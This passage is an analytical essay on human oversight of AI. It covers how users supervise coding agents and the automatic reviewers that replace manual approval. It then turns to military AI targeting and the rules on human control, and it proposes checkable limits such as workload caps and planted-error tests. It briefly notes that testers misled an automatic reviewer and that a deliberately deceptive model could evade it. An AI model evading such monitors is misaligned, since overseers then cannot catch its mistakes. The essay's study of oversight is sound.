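Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by a user's 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which means going from in the loop to on the loop. That is plausible, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but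 barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users don't interrupt the agent in more than 90% of steps. Interruptions are not always safety measures either, since in 17% of cases people stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

People also supervised agents less on harder tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks and 67% in the most complex. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving every step takes longer, but an agent's mistakes are probably also hardest to see in these tasks.

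In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic checking the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. This is the best-documented example of the last step in the argument about shortages, in which approval becomes a habit and the organisation then replaces it. Here the shortage was of each user's attention rather than of staff to approve actions. Users also wanted fewer interruptions, and Anthropic reports that business teams who use the automatic mode complete about 25% more changes to their code. Convenience and speed therefore explain the change at least as much as safety does.

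The new arrangements have several parts:

- *Automatic checks.* A separate program reviews risky actions, lets most of them proceed and blocks the rest. At OpenAI this cut the number of stops for human approval roughly 200-fold.
- *Review afterwards.* Staff or software examine finished sessions, either a sample or the ones that looked suspicious.
- *Stopping rules.* After repeated refusals, the agent has to stop or go back to asking a person.
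- *Questions from the agent.* Companies train agents to ask when instructions are unclear. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Neither company treats the automatic check as a guarantee. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead its reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer would not protect against a model that deliberately hid its intentions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on.

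Armies can copy only part of this. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the agents' actions were irreversible, whereas almost every strike is. Reviewing a sample afterwards works well for code that a developer can restore, but it cannot help someone who was killed because their name was wrongly on a list. Automatic checks are more promising as an addition to human review. Software could compare every proposed target with a list of schools and hospitals, without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. But a wrongly identified man is harder to detect than a command that deletes a database, because he looks like any other target on the screen, and a check that relied on the same faulty intelligence would approve the same mistake.

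### What the rules require

Most rules on human control that governments have adopted or proposed call for qualities such as appropriate judgement or effective supervision, and seldom specify anything an inspector could count.

| Rule or position | Staffing | Time per decision | Machines per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive on autonomy in weapons | Trained operators, but no number | None | No limit |
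| Red Cross position | Effective supervision, but no number | "Timely" intervention, but no minimum | No limit, but a limit on the scale of an operation |
| UN talks, November 2026 | No rules agreed yet | No rules agreed yet | No rules agreed yet |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Two people for one kind of system | None | No limit |

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and sets more specific rules. The armed services must test weapons under realistic conditions and train the people who use them. Operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions on and off. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review, as long as they do not select people as targets.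 The exemption exists because such defenses must act quickly, so a shortage of operators would not entitle a commander to claim it.

The directive governs weapons, but Maven is software that proposes targets to people. If an officer approves a target and a crew then fires an ordinary missile, no autonomous weapon is involved, no matter how briefly the officer looked at the proposal.

The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that governments negotiated in the UN's group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), has a similar gap. It keeps the usual definition of these weapons as ones that attack without human intervention. A 20-second approval is human intervention, so a treaty with that definition would probably not cover Lavender.

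The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed the most specific limits (ICRC, 2026). It wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of use, and allow their use only where no civilians are present. People would also have to be able to supervise the weapons effectively, intervene in time and switch them off. A limit on scale could reduce how much one person has to watch, but it would not require governments to provide enough supervisors or let them rest.

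In August the ICRC welcomed the experts' draft report for reflecting areas of agreement between governments, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 members met in Geneva in November. They agreed only to hold further discussions, aiming to develop new rules within two years, and left open whether any such rules would be binding. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

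Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or assesses borrowers. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support. These rules don't cover systems used only for military purposes, and most programming agents are not high-risk under the Act.

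Article 14 contains one staffing rule. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, nobody may act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Governments can waive this for policing and border control where they consider it disproportionate. The Act sets no minimum review time, so each person could still approve a match in a few seconds.

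These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed later deadlines of 2 December 2027 for most of them and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Regulators can write stricter limits when they want to, as the FAA did with its rule of one small drone per pilot.

### Limits that an inspector could check

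A workload limit would cap the number of proposals that each reviewer handles in an hour. The framework for organisations that use AI agents, discussed earlier, recommends a maximum review load. If a proper check takes six minutes and reviewers spend at most 70% of their time on checks, each could handle seven proposals an hour. A thousand targets in 24 hours would then need six reviewers on duty at a time, or about 27 people in total if it takes 4.5 people to keep each position staffed. Requiring two separate checks, as the EU does for biometric identification, would double that to 54.

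Those are small numbers for a force that has replaced 2,000 people with 20. Even at 1,000 proposals an hour, spending six minutes on each would take about 640 reviewers, a third of the staff of the 2003 cell. Finding enough people with the right training might still be difficult, and six minutes would be too short for a complicated case.

A minimum review time is simpler to enforce, because the software can keep the approval button locked until the time has passed. It should apply only to approvals, so a reviewer can always refuse at once. It might achieve little on its own, since participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiment deferred to a robot even with unlimited time. A rule would also need to guarantee reviewers access to the underlying video and intelligence.

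Tests with planted errors measure whether the checking works, whatever the workload. Anthropic's experiment is a model for this, and airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of bags. A military version would need a safeguard so that approving a false target could never start a real attack. It would also need many trials, because a reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted errors has a success rate of 90%, but a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. Results for a whole unit would be more reliable. Regular tests would also give reviewers practice at spotting mistakes that are otherwise rare.

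A right to halt would let reviewers stop the flow of proposals when they could no longer check them properly. Any proposal still waiting would stay unapproved. Someone not responsible for producing targets would need the final say over a halt. Otherwise, commanders could override it, as the Joint Staff overrode some refusals of drone patrols.

Commanders can object that all four measures slow them down, while an enemy may ignore such limits and strike first. Soldiers could die because a strike that would have protected them was delayed. Governments also cannot easily verify how long each other's officers spend on each target, so a country that kept to the rules might be the only one doing so.

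A workload limit need not reduce the number of strikes per day, because it restricts the number of proposals per person and an army can add reviewers. Each target would wait a few minutes longer, but speed matters much less for some targets than for others. A bridge will still be there after a second check. According to Abraham, the Israeli army often attacked the people on Lavender's lists in their homes at night, so it would seldom have lost the target by checking for ten more minutes. Intercepting incoming missiles leaves little time for checking, but a rule could exempt it, as the Pentagon's directive already partly does for its senior reviews.

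The objection is much stronger for mobile targets, such as a missile launcher that will drive away in five minutes. If hundreds of proposals arrive at once, reviewers can take the most urgent first, but some launchers will escape. An army could measure the effect of a workload limit by running the same exercise with and without one. It could place civilian vehicles among the targets, then count the launchers that escaped and the civilian vehicles that reviewers approved for attack.
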